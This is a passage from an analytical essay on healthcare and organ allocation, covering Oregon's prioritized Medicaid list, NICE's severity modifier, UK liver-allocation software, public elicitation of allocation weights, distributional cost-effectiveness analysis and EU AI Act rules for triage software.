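| Appendectomy | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 46.6 | $123 |

The arithmetic is correct. The price of one appendectomy would buy splints for 58 people with sore jaws, who would gain about 46 QALYs between them. But an ectopic pregnancy or appendicitis can kill within days, and few people would let a patient die to pay for the splints.

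### The rule of rescue, or bad data?

Hadorn attributed the conflict to the "rule of rescue", the duty people feel to save an identifiable person's life when they can. A formula that adds up small benefits across many patients cannot represent this duty. If Hadorn was right, the commissioners would have rejected the list even with perfect data.

David Eddy, a physician who specialised in this kind of analysis, put more of the blame on how Oregon had applied the method. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter responding to Eddy's review, lists the faults he found, including wrong costs, imprecise descriptions of health states and the omission of important values such as the rule of rescue. Because he counted that omission as a fault, the two explanations overlap.

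The ear-infection example supports Eddy. Clinicians had estimated that 1% of treated patients and 15% of untreated ones would be dead within five years, and 15% seems far too high for a chronic ear infection. If only 1% of untreated patients died and the other 14% were in perfect health, the net benefit would fall from 0.241 to 0.101, and the cost per QALY would rise from $90 to $215. The formula also assumed that the difference at five years would last for the remaining 64 years.

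*Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The computed 1990 list was meant to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness, but its correlation with the published estimates was −0.08, which indicates almost no relation. The correlation for the 1991 list, which the commissioners had reordered, was 0.39.

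Better data would have removed only some of the absurdities. Even when the cost per QALY is accurate, a cheap remedy for a minor complaint can rank above an expensive treatment that saves lives. DiPrete and Coffman concluded that the formula could show what it costs to remedy a condition but not how important it is to treat it.

### What happened when the commissioners took over

For the 1991 list, the commissioners sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories, which they ranked by discussion after public meetings. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. Within each category, the commissioners ordered treatments by net benefit, leaving out cost. They then went through the list line by line and moved items by hand. The state proposed to pay for the first 587.

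The federal government rejected the plan on 3 August 1992, objecting to both the survey and the commissioners' own judgement. Officials said the survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking. But the state's own analysis showed that replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

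Officials also objected to changes the commissioners had made by hand, because these favoured treatments that restore independence and the "ability to function". The officials thought this valued people without disabilities more highly, so abandoning the formula had not removed the discrimination complaint.

Oregon stopped using the survey, and its Health Services Commission sorted treatments by whether they prevented death and by cost. The commission then adjusted about 75% of the lines by hand for the list that took effect in February 1994, according to its *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*. DiPrete and Coffman say the federal limits on data made the commissioners' subjective judgement more important. Many of the public values that officials had removed from the calculation probably influenced the list again through that judgement, but an outsider could no longer measure their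 effect.

In 2006, the commission put its judgements into a new formula:

Score = category weight × (healthy life-years + suffering + effects on others + vulnerability + prevention of complications) × effectiveness × need for treatment

Commissioners score each item in the brackets, usually from 0 to 5, and cost only breaks ties. Prevention has a category weight of 95 and treatments for fatal conditions have a weight of 40, whereas in 1991 treatments that prevent death came first.

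Suppose a preventive service scores 8 in the brackets and 4 for effectiveness, and everyone with the condition needs it. Its total is 95 × 8 × 4 = 3,040. A treatment for a fatal illness that scores 15 and 5 gets 40 × 15 × 5 = 3,000 and ranks just below. If the commissioners gave the illness one more point for suffering, the treatment's total would be 3,200 and it would rank first. The computer sorts the services by totals that still depend on people's judgements.

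The list's future is uncertain. COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025) reports that six of the 11 members of a state work group voted in November 2025 to keep the list if the law allows. PW Lobby's *Death of the Oregon Health Plan?* describes a bill backed by state health officials that would remove the list from Oregon law. The officials say the federal government requires its removal.

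### How NICE committees depart from the cost per QALY

NICE has combined the cost per QALY with committee judgement from the start. Committees can consider how certain the evidence is and whether the calculation has missed a benefit.

For years, NICE also accepted higher costs for treatments that extended life near its end. In 2022, it replaced this policy with a severity modifier, after what Vallejo-Torres and colleagues describe as extensive review and public engagement. The modifier multiplies the QALYs gained by a number that depends on how many QALYs patients lose to the disease under current care:

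| QALYs lost to the disease | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 12, and less than 85% of those expected without it | 1 |
| 12 to 18, or 85% to 95% | 1.2 |
| At least 18, or at least 95% | 1.7 |

If the two tests give different multipliers, the higher one applies. Suppose patients could expect 16 QALYs without a disease but only 2 with it. They lose 14, so the multiplier is 1.2. A drug that costs £18,000 more than current care and gains 0.5 QALYs costs £36,000 per QALY, which is above NICE's new range. With the multiplier, the gain counts as 0.6 QALYs and the cost falls to £30,000 per QALY, which is within the range.

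The severity modifier turned a special case into a rule, so committees no longer have to decide from scratch whether each serious disease deserves extra weight. However, patients just below a cut-off get no extra weight. NICE considered a similar allowance for innovation and rejected it because a working group found it lacked moral and empirical justification.

Helen Dakin and colleagues measured how closely committees followed the cost per QALY in decisions up to 2011. Cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82% of the decisions. A treatment had a 25% chance of rejection at £27,000 per QALY and an even chance at about £40,000, which was above the top of the official range at the time, £30,000. Committees therefore used the figure as a strong guide rather than a fixed limit. These results predate the severity modifier, so they don't show how often committees depart from the range now.

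### An appeals panel for unusual liver patients

Software that ranks individual patients needs a formal route for exceptions, because nobody deliberates over each case. The UK's National Appeals Panel considers patients outside the standard criteria for the liver list. Each of the seven adult transplant centres has one vote, except the centre that submits the appeal, and an appeal normally needs four votes.

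The panel can consider factors that the Transplant Benefit Score leaves out. A patient may qualify because their quality of life is poor despite the best treatment and a transplant should improve it. The panel also looks for a better than 50% chance that the patient will survive five years with an acceptable quality of life.

From 2011 to 2020, it received 149 appeals. It approved 128 and declined 19, and centres withdrew the other two. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant, and 90% of those were alive after five years, compared with about 83% nationally for a first, non-urgent transplant.

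The panel's results are encouraging, but the comparison does not show that its patients do better than others. Its transplant recipients had a median age of 39, compared with about 55 for adults joining the non-urgent list, and younger people tend to live longer. The survival figure also leaves out the 23 approved adults who did not receive a transplant, including 10 whom doctors removed from the list because their condition had worsened. No patient whose appeal failed received a transplant, so nobody knows how those patients would have done with one.

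Approval lets a patient join the list but does not change their benefit score, so they can still wait behind others for years. The panel can also approve a place on the super-urgent list, which takes priority over the score, and it approved 52 of 56 such requests for adults. This route does not help someone who already meets the standard criteria for joining the list but has a low score. Many of the younger patients described earlier were in this position.

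### One error reaches every patient

On 11 September 2019, NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new rules for offering kidneys and pancreases. The same update included an "unexpected and untested change" to the liver software, which altered how many patients appeared as candidates for named offers. The service removed the change on 19 September.

At the average rate for the scheme's first ninety months, centres would have received about 30 named offers in those eight days. The summary of NHS Blood and Transplant's review does not report how many patients missed an offer or whether anyone was harmed. A mistake by one centre's committee would have affected only that centre's patients, but this mistake could affect patients anywhere in the UK.

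A central system also lets staff correct everyone's ranking at once, if they notice the error. The 2019 fault lasted eight days. The estimate that made hospital patients seem safer than they were stayed in use for more than seven months, until the monitoring committee and liver advisers had discussed it. The original estimates for cancer patients, which gave implausible results, were used for four and a half years. People quickly notice when software stops producing the expected list of names, but they may take longer to notice a plausible list in the wrong order.

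### Very small differences can decide

The UK liver score has five decimal places, so it can rank one patient above another on a difference of 0.00001 of a day, which is less than one second of predicted survival. If two scores are equal, NHS Blood and Transplant policy puts the patient with the lower registration number first.

The forecasts are far less precise than that. A new blood test can change a patient's expected survival by hundreds of days, as the doubled-risk example showed. Two patients with scores of 800.00001 and 800.00000 have medically equal claims to the liver, yet the software always ranks one ahead of the other. A committee might call them equal and look for another reason to choose, or draw lots, as the Massachusetts ventilator plan required in a final tie.

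The case for breaking ties by decimal places is that they are hard to manipulate. A doctor who could treat close scores as equal would have to decide how close is close enough, and might decide differently for a patient they knew.

### Do staff overrule the software?

Leaving the final decision to a person helps only if that person is willing to disagree with the software. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

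There are similar signs in care management, although allocating care is a different task from reading an image. Doctors corrected little of the racial bias in the cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and naviHealth gave staff a reason to keep stays close to nH Predict's forecasts. Pressure from managers can lead staff to follow a computer just as trust in it can, so telling them to use their own judgement may not be enough.

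Liver surgeons do overrule the software, but only by refusing its offers. In the first ninety months, 6,788 offers to named patients involved livers that surgeons eventually transplanted. Named patients on the non-urgent lists received only about 2,600 of those livers, so clinicians often refused a liver that another patient then received. A centre that accepts a named offer must give the liver to the named patient, even if it considers someone else on its list more deserving.

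Clinicians keep more discretion over super-urgent patients. If a centre has two of them and wants to treat the one lower on the list first, its surgeon must discuss this with the centres ranked above and report the outcome to the transplant service.

### The "Accuracy Trap"

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) argue in *The Accuracy Trap* that a more accurate ranking can widen the gap between groups when places are scarce. If one group has higher scores on average but the groups overlap, a noisy ranking sometimes selects people with lower scores by accident, which gives the lower-scoring group a better chance. An accurate ranking removes these accidents, so fewer people from that group are selected.

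Their measure of the gap is the ratio between the two groups' chances of selection. When places are very scarce, it follows this approximate rule:

ln(ratio) ≈ t × ρ × Δ

Here t is the score a person needs for selection, ρ is the ranking's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ is the difference between the groups' average true scores. Scarcity raises t, and because t multiplies ρ, improving accuracy has a larger effect when there are fewer places.

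The table shows the results of their model for two equally large groups with average true scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the values in their simulation. Scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of people selected | Ratio at accuracy 0.2 | Ratio at accuracy 0.6 | Ratio at accuracy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

As places become scarcer, the gap between the two groups' selection rates widens as a ratio but narrows in percentage points. With perfect accuracy and places for half the people, 60% of the higher-scoring group and 40% of the other are selected, a difference of 20 percentage points. With places for 5%, the figures are 7.4% and 2.6%, a difference of less than five points. Moon and colleagues prefer the ratio because differences in percentage points always look small when almost everyone misses out.

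They found the same pattern in real records of 583 families known to a Toronto child welfare agency and of more than 135,000 American breast cancer patients. They ranked the cancer patients by predicted risk of dying within five years. When there were places for 5% of these patients, the ranking selected 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients.

Here the gap favours Black patients because their predicted risk is higher. If they are in greater danger and the treatment would help them, a fair ranking should produce the wider gap, and adding noise would give some places to people who need them less. If the software ranked the same patients by expected survival instead, greater accuracy would work against Black patients. The trap is therefore a reason to examine what the score measures before making it more accurate.

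The researchers varied accuracy by adding random noise to existing scores, so they did not test the effect of building a better model. Such a model might change the average scores as well as reduce the noise.

Moon and colleagues suggest increasing the number of places, or using wide bands with a lottery in each. In the simulated population, with places for 5% of people, a lottery among the top 20% would reduce the ratio from 2.9 to about 2.0. But three-quarters of the band would miss out, including many of the people with the highest scores. An inconsistent committee might accidentally have a similar equalising effect, but only if its errors did not favour one group.

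### What committees get wrong

In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which dialysis patients would live, without a written rule to follow. The city's new dialysis centre had far more patients than machines. Doctors first ruled out those who were medically unsuitable, and then the committee's seven anonymous members, most of them not doctors, chose from the rest. They considered income, marital status, number of dependants, education, occupation and "future potential". *Life* magazine described their work in 1962, and critics later accused them of choosing patients who resembled themselves.

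Software could also rank patients by income, but someone would have to write that criterion down, and others could then find it and object. Members of the Seattle committee could act on a preference without stating it or knowing they had it.

Committees can also disagree with one another. Until May 2019, each of 11 American regions had its own board to decide which liver patients should get higher priority than their scores gave them. Approval rates differed between regions, and OPTN replaced the boards with a national one. The regions may have had different patients, so the different rates do not prove that the boards would have disagreed about the same person.

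To test whether a decision depends on which committee makes it, researchers have to give two committees the same cases. The organisers of the NeurIPS computer science conference did so in 2014, when two committees separately judged 166 research papers. They disagreed about 43 of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. This result may not carry over to patients, partly because criteria for transplants are usually more specific than criteria for papers. But a patient near the cut-off might face similar odds if the decision depends on which panel meets that week.

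Speed is another advantage of software. A centre has 45 minutes to respond to a liver offer, while the National Appeals Panel allows five working days for an ordinary appeal and 12 hours for a super-urgent one. Donors after brain death provide about two livers a day, and the order of patients changes with each liver, so no committee could compare everyone on the list each time.

A written rule is also easier to test than a committee's judgement. Researchers could run the same simulated patients through the UK liver score with and without cancer, whereas a committee can't forget the first version of a patient before judging the second. Officials in Oregon could calculate how far each service would move in the ranking without the survey, but they had no similar calculation for the commissioners' judgement.

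A rule can also protect decisions from political pressure. Oregon's legislature decides how much of the list to fund but cannot move a treatment up or down. If lawmakers want to stop paying for one treatment, they must also stop paying for everything below it. A committee that decided each case separately would give a well-connected patient or company more chances to ask for an exception.

### Comparing them directly

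No study seems to have compared the results of a committee and an allocation score on the same waiting-list patients. Oregon changed its data, method and legal limits at the same time. The UK liver scheme also changed several things at once, so its early fall in deaths does not show the effect of software alone.

A transplant service could run part of this test without risk to patients by removing names from old records, asking two separate panels to rank the same 50 people for the same liver, and comparing both rankings with the score. This would show how often the panels disagreed, whether they favoured particular groups and which patients they would rank differently from the score. It could not show who would have lived longest, because each patient's survival was observed only with that liver or only without it.

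## Who should choose the weights, and can the public be asked?

Expert committees usually choose the weights in an allocation score, sometimes after consulting patients and the public. Researchers can also work out weights from people's answers to simple choices. Those weights depend on what the questions compare, who answers and how the designer combines the answers.

### Asking people to compare goals

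In 2021, OPTN was planning to replace its kidney rules, which sort patients into fixed classes, with a single points score like the one now used for lungs. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) lists ten attributes that would earn points, grouped under five goals: medical urgency, survival after a transplant, patient biology (such as blood group), access for particular patients, and ease of placement.

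That autumn, OPTN's kidney committee ran an exercise to find out how much people thought each attribute should count. OPTN opened such exercises to anyone. Participants saw two attributes at a time, such as blood type and distance, and said which mattered more for ranking a patient, all else being equal.

The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, a method from the 1970s that turns such comparisons into weights. In the standard version, people also say how much more important one item is than another. Suppose someone says that urgency matters twice as much as survival and six times as much as distance, and that survival matters three times as much as distance. The weights are then 60% for urgency, 30% for survival and 10% for distance. If they had said that urgency mattered only three times as much as distance, their answers would conflict, and the method would produce compromise weights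 of about 53%, 33% and 14%.

The committee also consulted focus groups of patients and of organisations that recover donor organs. It then chose a first set of weights. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses US transplant data, agreed to simulate them in 2022.

People who volunteer for an exercise like this may have a stake in the result, so their answers are not a reliable guide to what the public thinks. The question is also hard to answer well because participants compared the attributes without being given any amounts. Whether survival matters more than distance depends on whether two patients' expected survival differs by a month or by ten years.

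Besides the weights, a score depends on the scales that convert each attribute into points, and the committee chose those scales. The scale for distance gives full points up to 50 nautical miles, 85% at 250 miles, 25% at 500 and none at 5,181. If distance were worth 10 points, a patient 500 miles away would get 6 points fewer than one 250 miles away, while a patient 5,181 miles away would get only 2.5 points fewer than the one 500 miles away.

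### Working backwards from the results

After the first simulations, the committee began working with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Committee members described the results they wanted, and the MIT team looked for sets of weights that would balance them. The team also showed members how outcomes would change as an attribute gained priority. Temple lists the objectives, which include these:

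| Attribute | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Antibodies | Equal access at all levels, and the most access possible for the patients who are hardest to match |
| Blood group | No loss of access, especially for groups O and B |
| Expected survival and kidney quality | The best kidneys for candidates likely to live longest, with equal access for the other 80% |
| Waiting time | The longest possible median waiting time among people who receive a kidney |
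| Distance | As little travel as possible, especially for lower-quality kidneys |

This lets members argue about consequences instead of percentages. But the objectives are still value judgements, and for seven of the ten attributes the objective was to keep patients' existing priority, transplant rates or access. Temple explains that the main aim at first was to introduce the points score with as little disruption as possible.

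In September 2023, OPTN's board added new aims, including fewer unused kidneys and fewer kidneys allocated out of sequence. SRTR had to extend its simulator to predict whether anyone would use a given kidney. Even the best version slightly underestimated how many would go unused, and no version could reliably predict how long a kidney would spend in cold storage.

OPTN paused the project in July 2025 (OPTN, 2025). At a meeting that month, the chair of its kidney committee acknowledged members' frustration after so much work. The committee turned to smaller projects, including an update to the survival score in the current rules. By November 2025, four years after the public exercise, OPTN had not used the new weights to rank patients.

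### Asking what a heart policy should achieve

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that exercises like the kidney one ask about the wrong thing. People may know what they want a transplant system to achieve without knowing which rule would achieve it. The researchers therefore asked people to compare the results of whole policies, and left a computer to find the rule:

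1. With advice from clinicians, the researchers chose six outcomes. One was life-years gained per donor, with no adjustment for quality of life.
2. Each participant saw two sets of outcomes side by side and chose one, or answered "too close to call".
3. The software assumed that people value a policy by multiplying each outcome by a weight and adding up the results. It used each answer to rule out weights that didn't fit.
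4. If 30 questions did not give a precise enough estimate, a second method compared the remaining candidates until one was left.
5. The researchers averaged the participants' weights.
6. They calculated the best possible allocation of hearts for January to March 2019 with hindsight, trained a neural network to imitate it, and tested the network on April to December.

An example with two outcomes shows how the third step works. Let w be the weight on life-years and 1 − w the weight on access for disadvantaged patients. Policy A scores 0.8 on life-years and 0.6 on access, and policy B scores 0.6 and 0.8. Someone who prefers A to B must have a w above 0.5. If they also prefer A to a third policy that scores 0.96 and 0.28, their w must be below about 0.67. After two answers, the possible range for w has narrowed from 0–1 to about 0.5–0.67.

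Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey, answering about 40 questions on average. The researchers excluded people who quit, typically after about eight questions. The table gives the participants' average weights and the simulated monthly results of three policies. Under one of these, every heart goes to the patient with the most life-years to gain.

| Outcome | Average weight (standard deviation) | Current US policy | Most life-years first | Learned policy |
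|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Share of patients transplanted within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients with blood group O or many antibodies | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
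| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Overall value under the average weights | – | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

The learned policy reached 95% of the value achievable with perfect foresight, compared with 92% for the simple rule, which used no public input, and 66% for current policy. The participants' weights mainly improved access. Compared with the simple rule, the learned policy produced about 0.1 fewer life-years per donor but raised the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities by more than five percentage points.

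The large gain in life-years depends on the simulator's forecasts, and the weights are uncertain. The average of 0.37 comes from only 26 people, so sampling error alone could easily move it by 0.07 in either direction, and academics may not share other people's priorities. The software also rescaled every outcome to run from 0 to 1, so the weight depends on the range used for life-years and doesn't mean that life-years are 37% of what people care about.

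The paper's sample screen has a more specific problem. For one option, it shows 3,857 transplants and 2,324 waiting-list deaths a year, a total of more than 6,000, although both figures are calculated from about 5,000 patients. The paper defines waiting-list survival as a rate among patients who do not receive a transplant. By that definition, the other option would prevent about 130 deaths a year, not the 692 shown. If other screens had the same error, participants may have given waiting-list survival more weight than they would have with correct figures.

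To check the weights, the researchers asked each person ten more questions. The weights correctly predicted 80% of the answers in which people expressed a preference. Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in writing, and the researchers gave these explanations to language models to see whether the models could predict the answers better. The best language-model method correctly predicted 103 of 130 answers, while the weights predicted 107. This result gives no reason to prefer the more complicated method, though a difference of four answers does not show that people think in weighted sums.

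### Choosing between kidney patients

Zilberstein and colleagues contrast their approach with work on kidney exchange, in which people with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In 2020, Rachel Freedman and colleagues published a method for basing priorities in these swaps on the public's views. They first asked people which traits should count. They then asked others to choose between two patients at a time. The patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and other illness (none, or skin cancer in remission).

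A statistical model turned the choices into a weight for each of the eight types of patient. Young, healthy people who rarely drank got the highest weight. The algorithm arranged as many transplants as it could, and used the weights only to choose between plans with the same number of transplants. In simulations, using weights made some types of patient noticeably less likely to get a kidney, but the exact weights made little difference as long as the order of the types stayed the same.

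Freedman's question is easier to understand than a table of six outcomes, and participants can see what kind of person would not get the kidney. But it also encourages them to judge who deserves treatment. Someone who puts the lighter drinker first may expect the kidney to last longer or may want to punish drinking, and both reasons produce the same weight.

Answers to such questions aren't entirely stable. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that asked the same people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the choice difficult. Researchers who ask each question only once will treat some of these passing answers as firm values.

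Members of the same research group later interviewed 20 people about how they made these choices. Some used rules of thumb, some changed their minds, and some felt they had too little information to decide. This supports letting people answer "too close to call", as the heart study did, because a forced choice can make uncertainty look like a preference.

### Giving more weight to worse-off groups

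Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis addresses how much extra weight a health gain should get when it goes to people who are worse off. Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis adds up QALYs regardless of who gains them. The distributional version records which groups gain health and which lose it because the money is no longer available for other care.

Suppose better-off people can expect 74 QALYs over their lives and worse-off people 62. A health service can afford only one of two programmes. Either one would displace other care that would have given each group 30 QALYs.

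| | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Net total, equal weights | Net total, worse-off group's QALYs count seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic programme | 80 − 30 = 50 | 20 − 30 = −10 | 40 | 50 − 70 = −20 |
| Home-visit programme | 30 − 30 = 0 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 20 | 0 + 140 = 140 |

With equal weights, the clinic programme is better. The home-visit programme becomes better once a QALY for the worse-off group counts about 1.7 times as much as one for the other group. Above a weight of five, the clinic programme is worse than doing nothing, because the worse-off group's losses outweigh the other group's gains.

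Economists often calculate the weight from a single number, ε, which measures how much people dislike inequality in health:

Weight = (lifetime QALYs of the better-off group ÷ lifetime QALYs of the worse-off group)^ε

If ε is 0, everyone's QALYs count equally. An ε of 3 gives a weight of 1.7 in this example, and an ε of 11 gives a weight of 7. Robson and colleagues surveyed 246 members of the public in England for a 2017 study, and the median answer implied an ε of about 11.

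A designer could put such a weight into an allocation score by multiplying each patient's expected gain by the weight for their group. With a weight of seven, a patient from a poor neighbourhood who would gain two years would rank above one from a rich neighbourhood who would gain 13. People who accept a weight of seven when comparing programmes might well reject this result. The public's answers about budgets are therefore weak evidence for a rule about patients, and the designer should ask the public about the decision the software will make.

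### Prejudice, disagreement and wording

The public may want to give disabled or older people less than a fair share. The federal officials who rejected Oregon's list in 1992 believed that the ratings from its telephone survey reflected stereotypes about disability. Surveying more people would only have measured those stereotypes more precisely.

The best reply is to decide which traits may count before asking how much they should count. The law already does some of this. US rules ban discounting the value of extending disabled people's lives, and age and race discrimination laws apply to federally funded transplant programmes. The federal organ allocation rule requires OPTN to base its policies on sound medical judgement and allows a patient's place of residence to count only as far as medical and practical aims require. So a public vote to put local patients first out of loyalty could not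 justify giving them extra points for living nearby.

Legal limits on traits cannot remove every effect of prejudice, since a permitted trait can stand in for a banned one. The heart study instead avoided the problem by never showing participants a patient's age or disability. But none of its six outcomes measures how older or disabled patients would fare. A policy that more than doubled life-years gained might do so partly by moving hearts from older people to younger ones, and a participant who objected to that would have had no way to notice.

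Averages can also hide disagreement. In the heart study, the weights for patients with blood group O or many antibodies averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have weighted this outcome far more heavily than the others did.

Averaging people's weights can favour a policy that half of them value very little. Suppose half the public gives life-years a weight of 0.9 and access 0.1, and the other half does the reverse. One policy scores 1 on life-years and 0 on access, and a compromise scores 0.45 on both. Under the average weights, the first policy wins by 0.5 to 0.45. Half the public values that policy at 0.9 and the other half at only 0.1, while everyone values the compromise at 0.45. Averaging is reasonable for someone who wants the highest total satisfaction, but Zilberstein and colleagues point out that other methods exist. A transplant service could calculate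 the best policy for each large group of respondents and look for one that no group strongly opposes.

The wording of a question can also change people's answers. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of people chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 lives for certain over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same certain option was described as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. The heart study's screen showed both survival rates and numbers of deaths, which may have reduced this effect. Researchers can also give each half of the participants a different wording. If the two versions produce different rankings of patients, researchers haven't found a stable public preference on that point, and a committee will have to decide and explain why.

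### What the EU requires of emergency triage software

The European Union's AI Act classifies software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must control risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Before using such a system, a public hospital must also assess how it could affect fundamental rights.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk AI category in May 2026. According to a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), software that ranks emergency department patients is high-risk under the draft even if it makes no clinical assessment. Having a doctor review the result does not change this. Appointment systems and tools that transcribe emergency calls are outside the category.

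An organ allocation score is not emergency triage, so it would be high-risk only for another reason, such as being a medical device or deciding who is eligible for public health care. In its examples, the European Commission treats software that invites people to preventive screening as high-risk under the eligibility heading if it also checks whether they are eligible, but not if it only identifies people who need preventive care. Some care-management software might therefore fall outside that part of the Act.

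These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and the European Union text gives the new dates:

| System | Date the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Emergency triage and other uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
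| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date above |

Triage software that is also a medical device may have to follow both the AI Act and the medical device rules. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* notes that the amendment lets officials limit how the AI Act applies where the rules for a product already contain similar requirements.

The AI Act does not specify whether a hospital should maximise lives saved, life-years or QALYs, or who should choose the weights. Yilmaz and Parziale (2026) argue in *Do the EHDS, GDPR and AI Act Protect Against the Risk* that a health system could therefore comply fully with EU law and still disadvantage disabled people, older people and patients with rare diseases. Better data can correct wrong forecasts, but a cost-effectiveness threshold can be unfair even when the forecasts are right.

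Their argument is strongest for rare diseases, where treatments often cost more per patient and the evidence comes from small, varied groups. Their claim that people in poor health gain fewer QALYs is weaker, because it applies to added years of life but not to treatments that improve health. They propose that officials assess how such a system distributes benefits between groups, and a distributional cost-effectiveness analysis could help with this.
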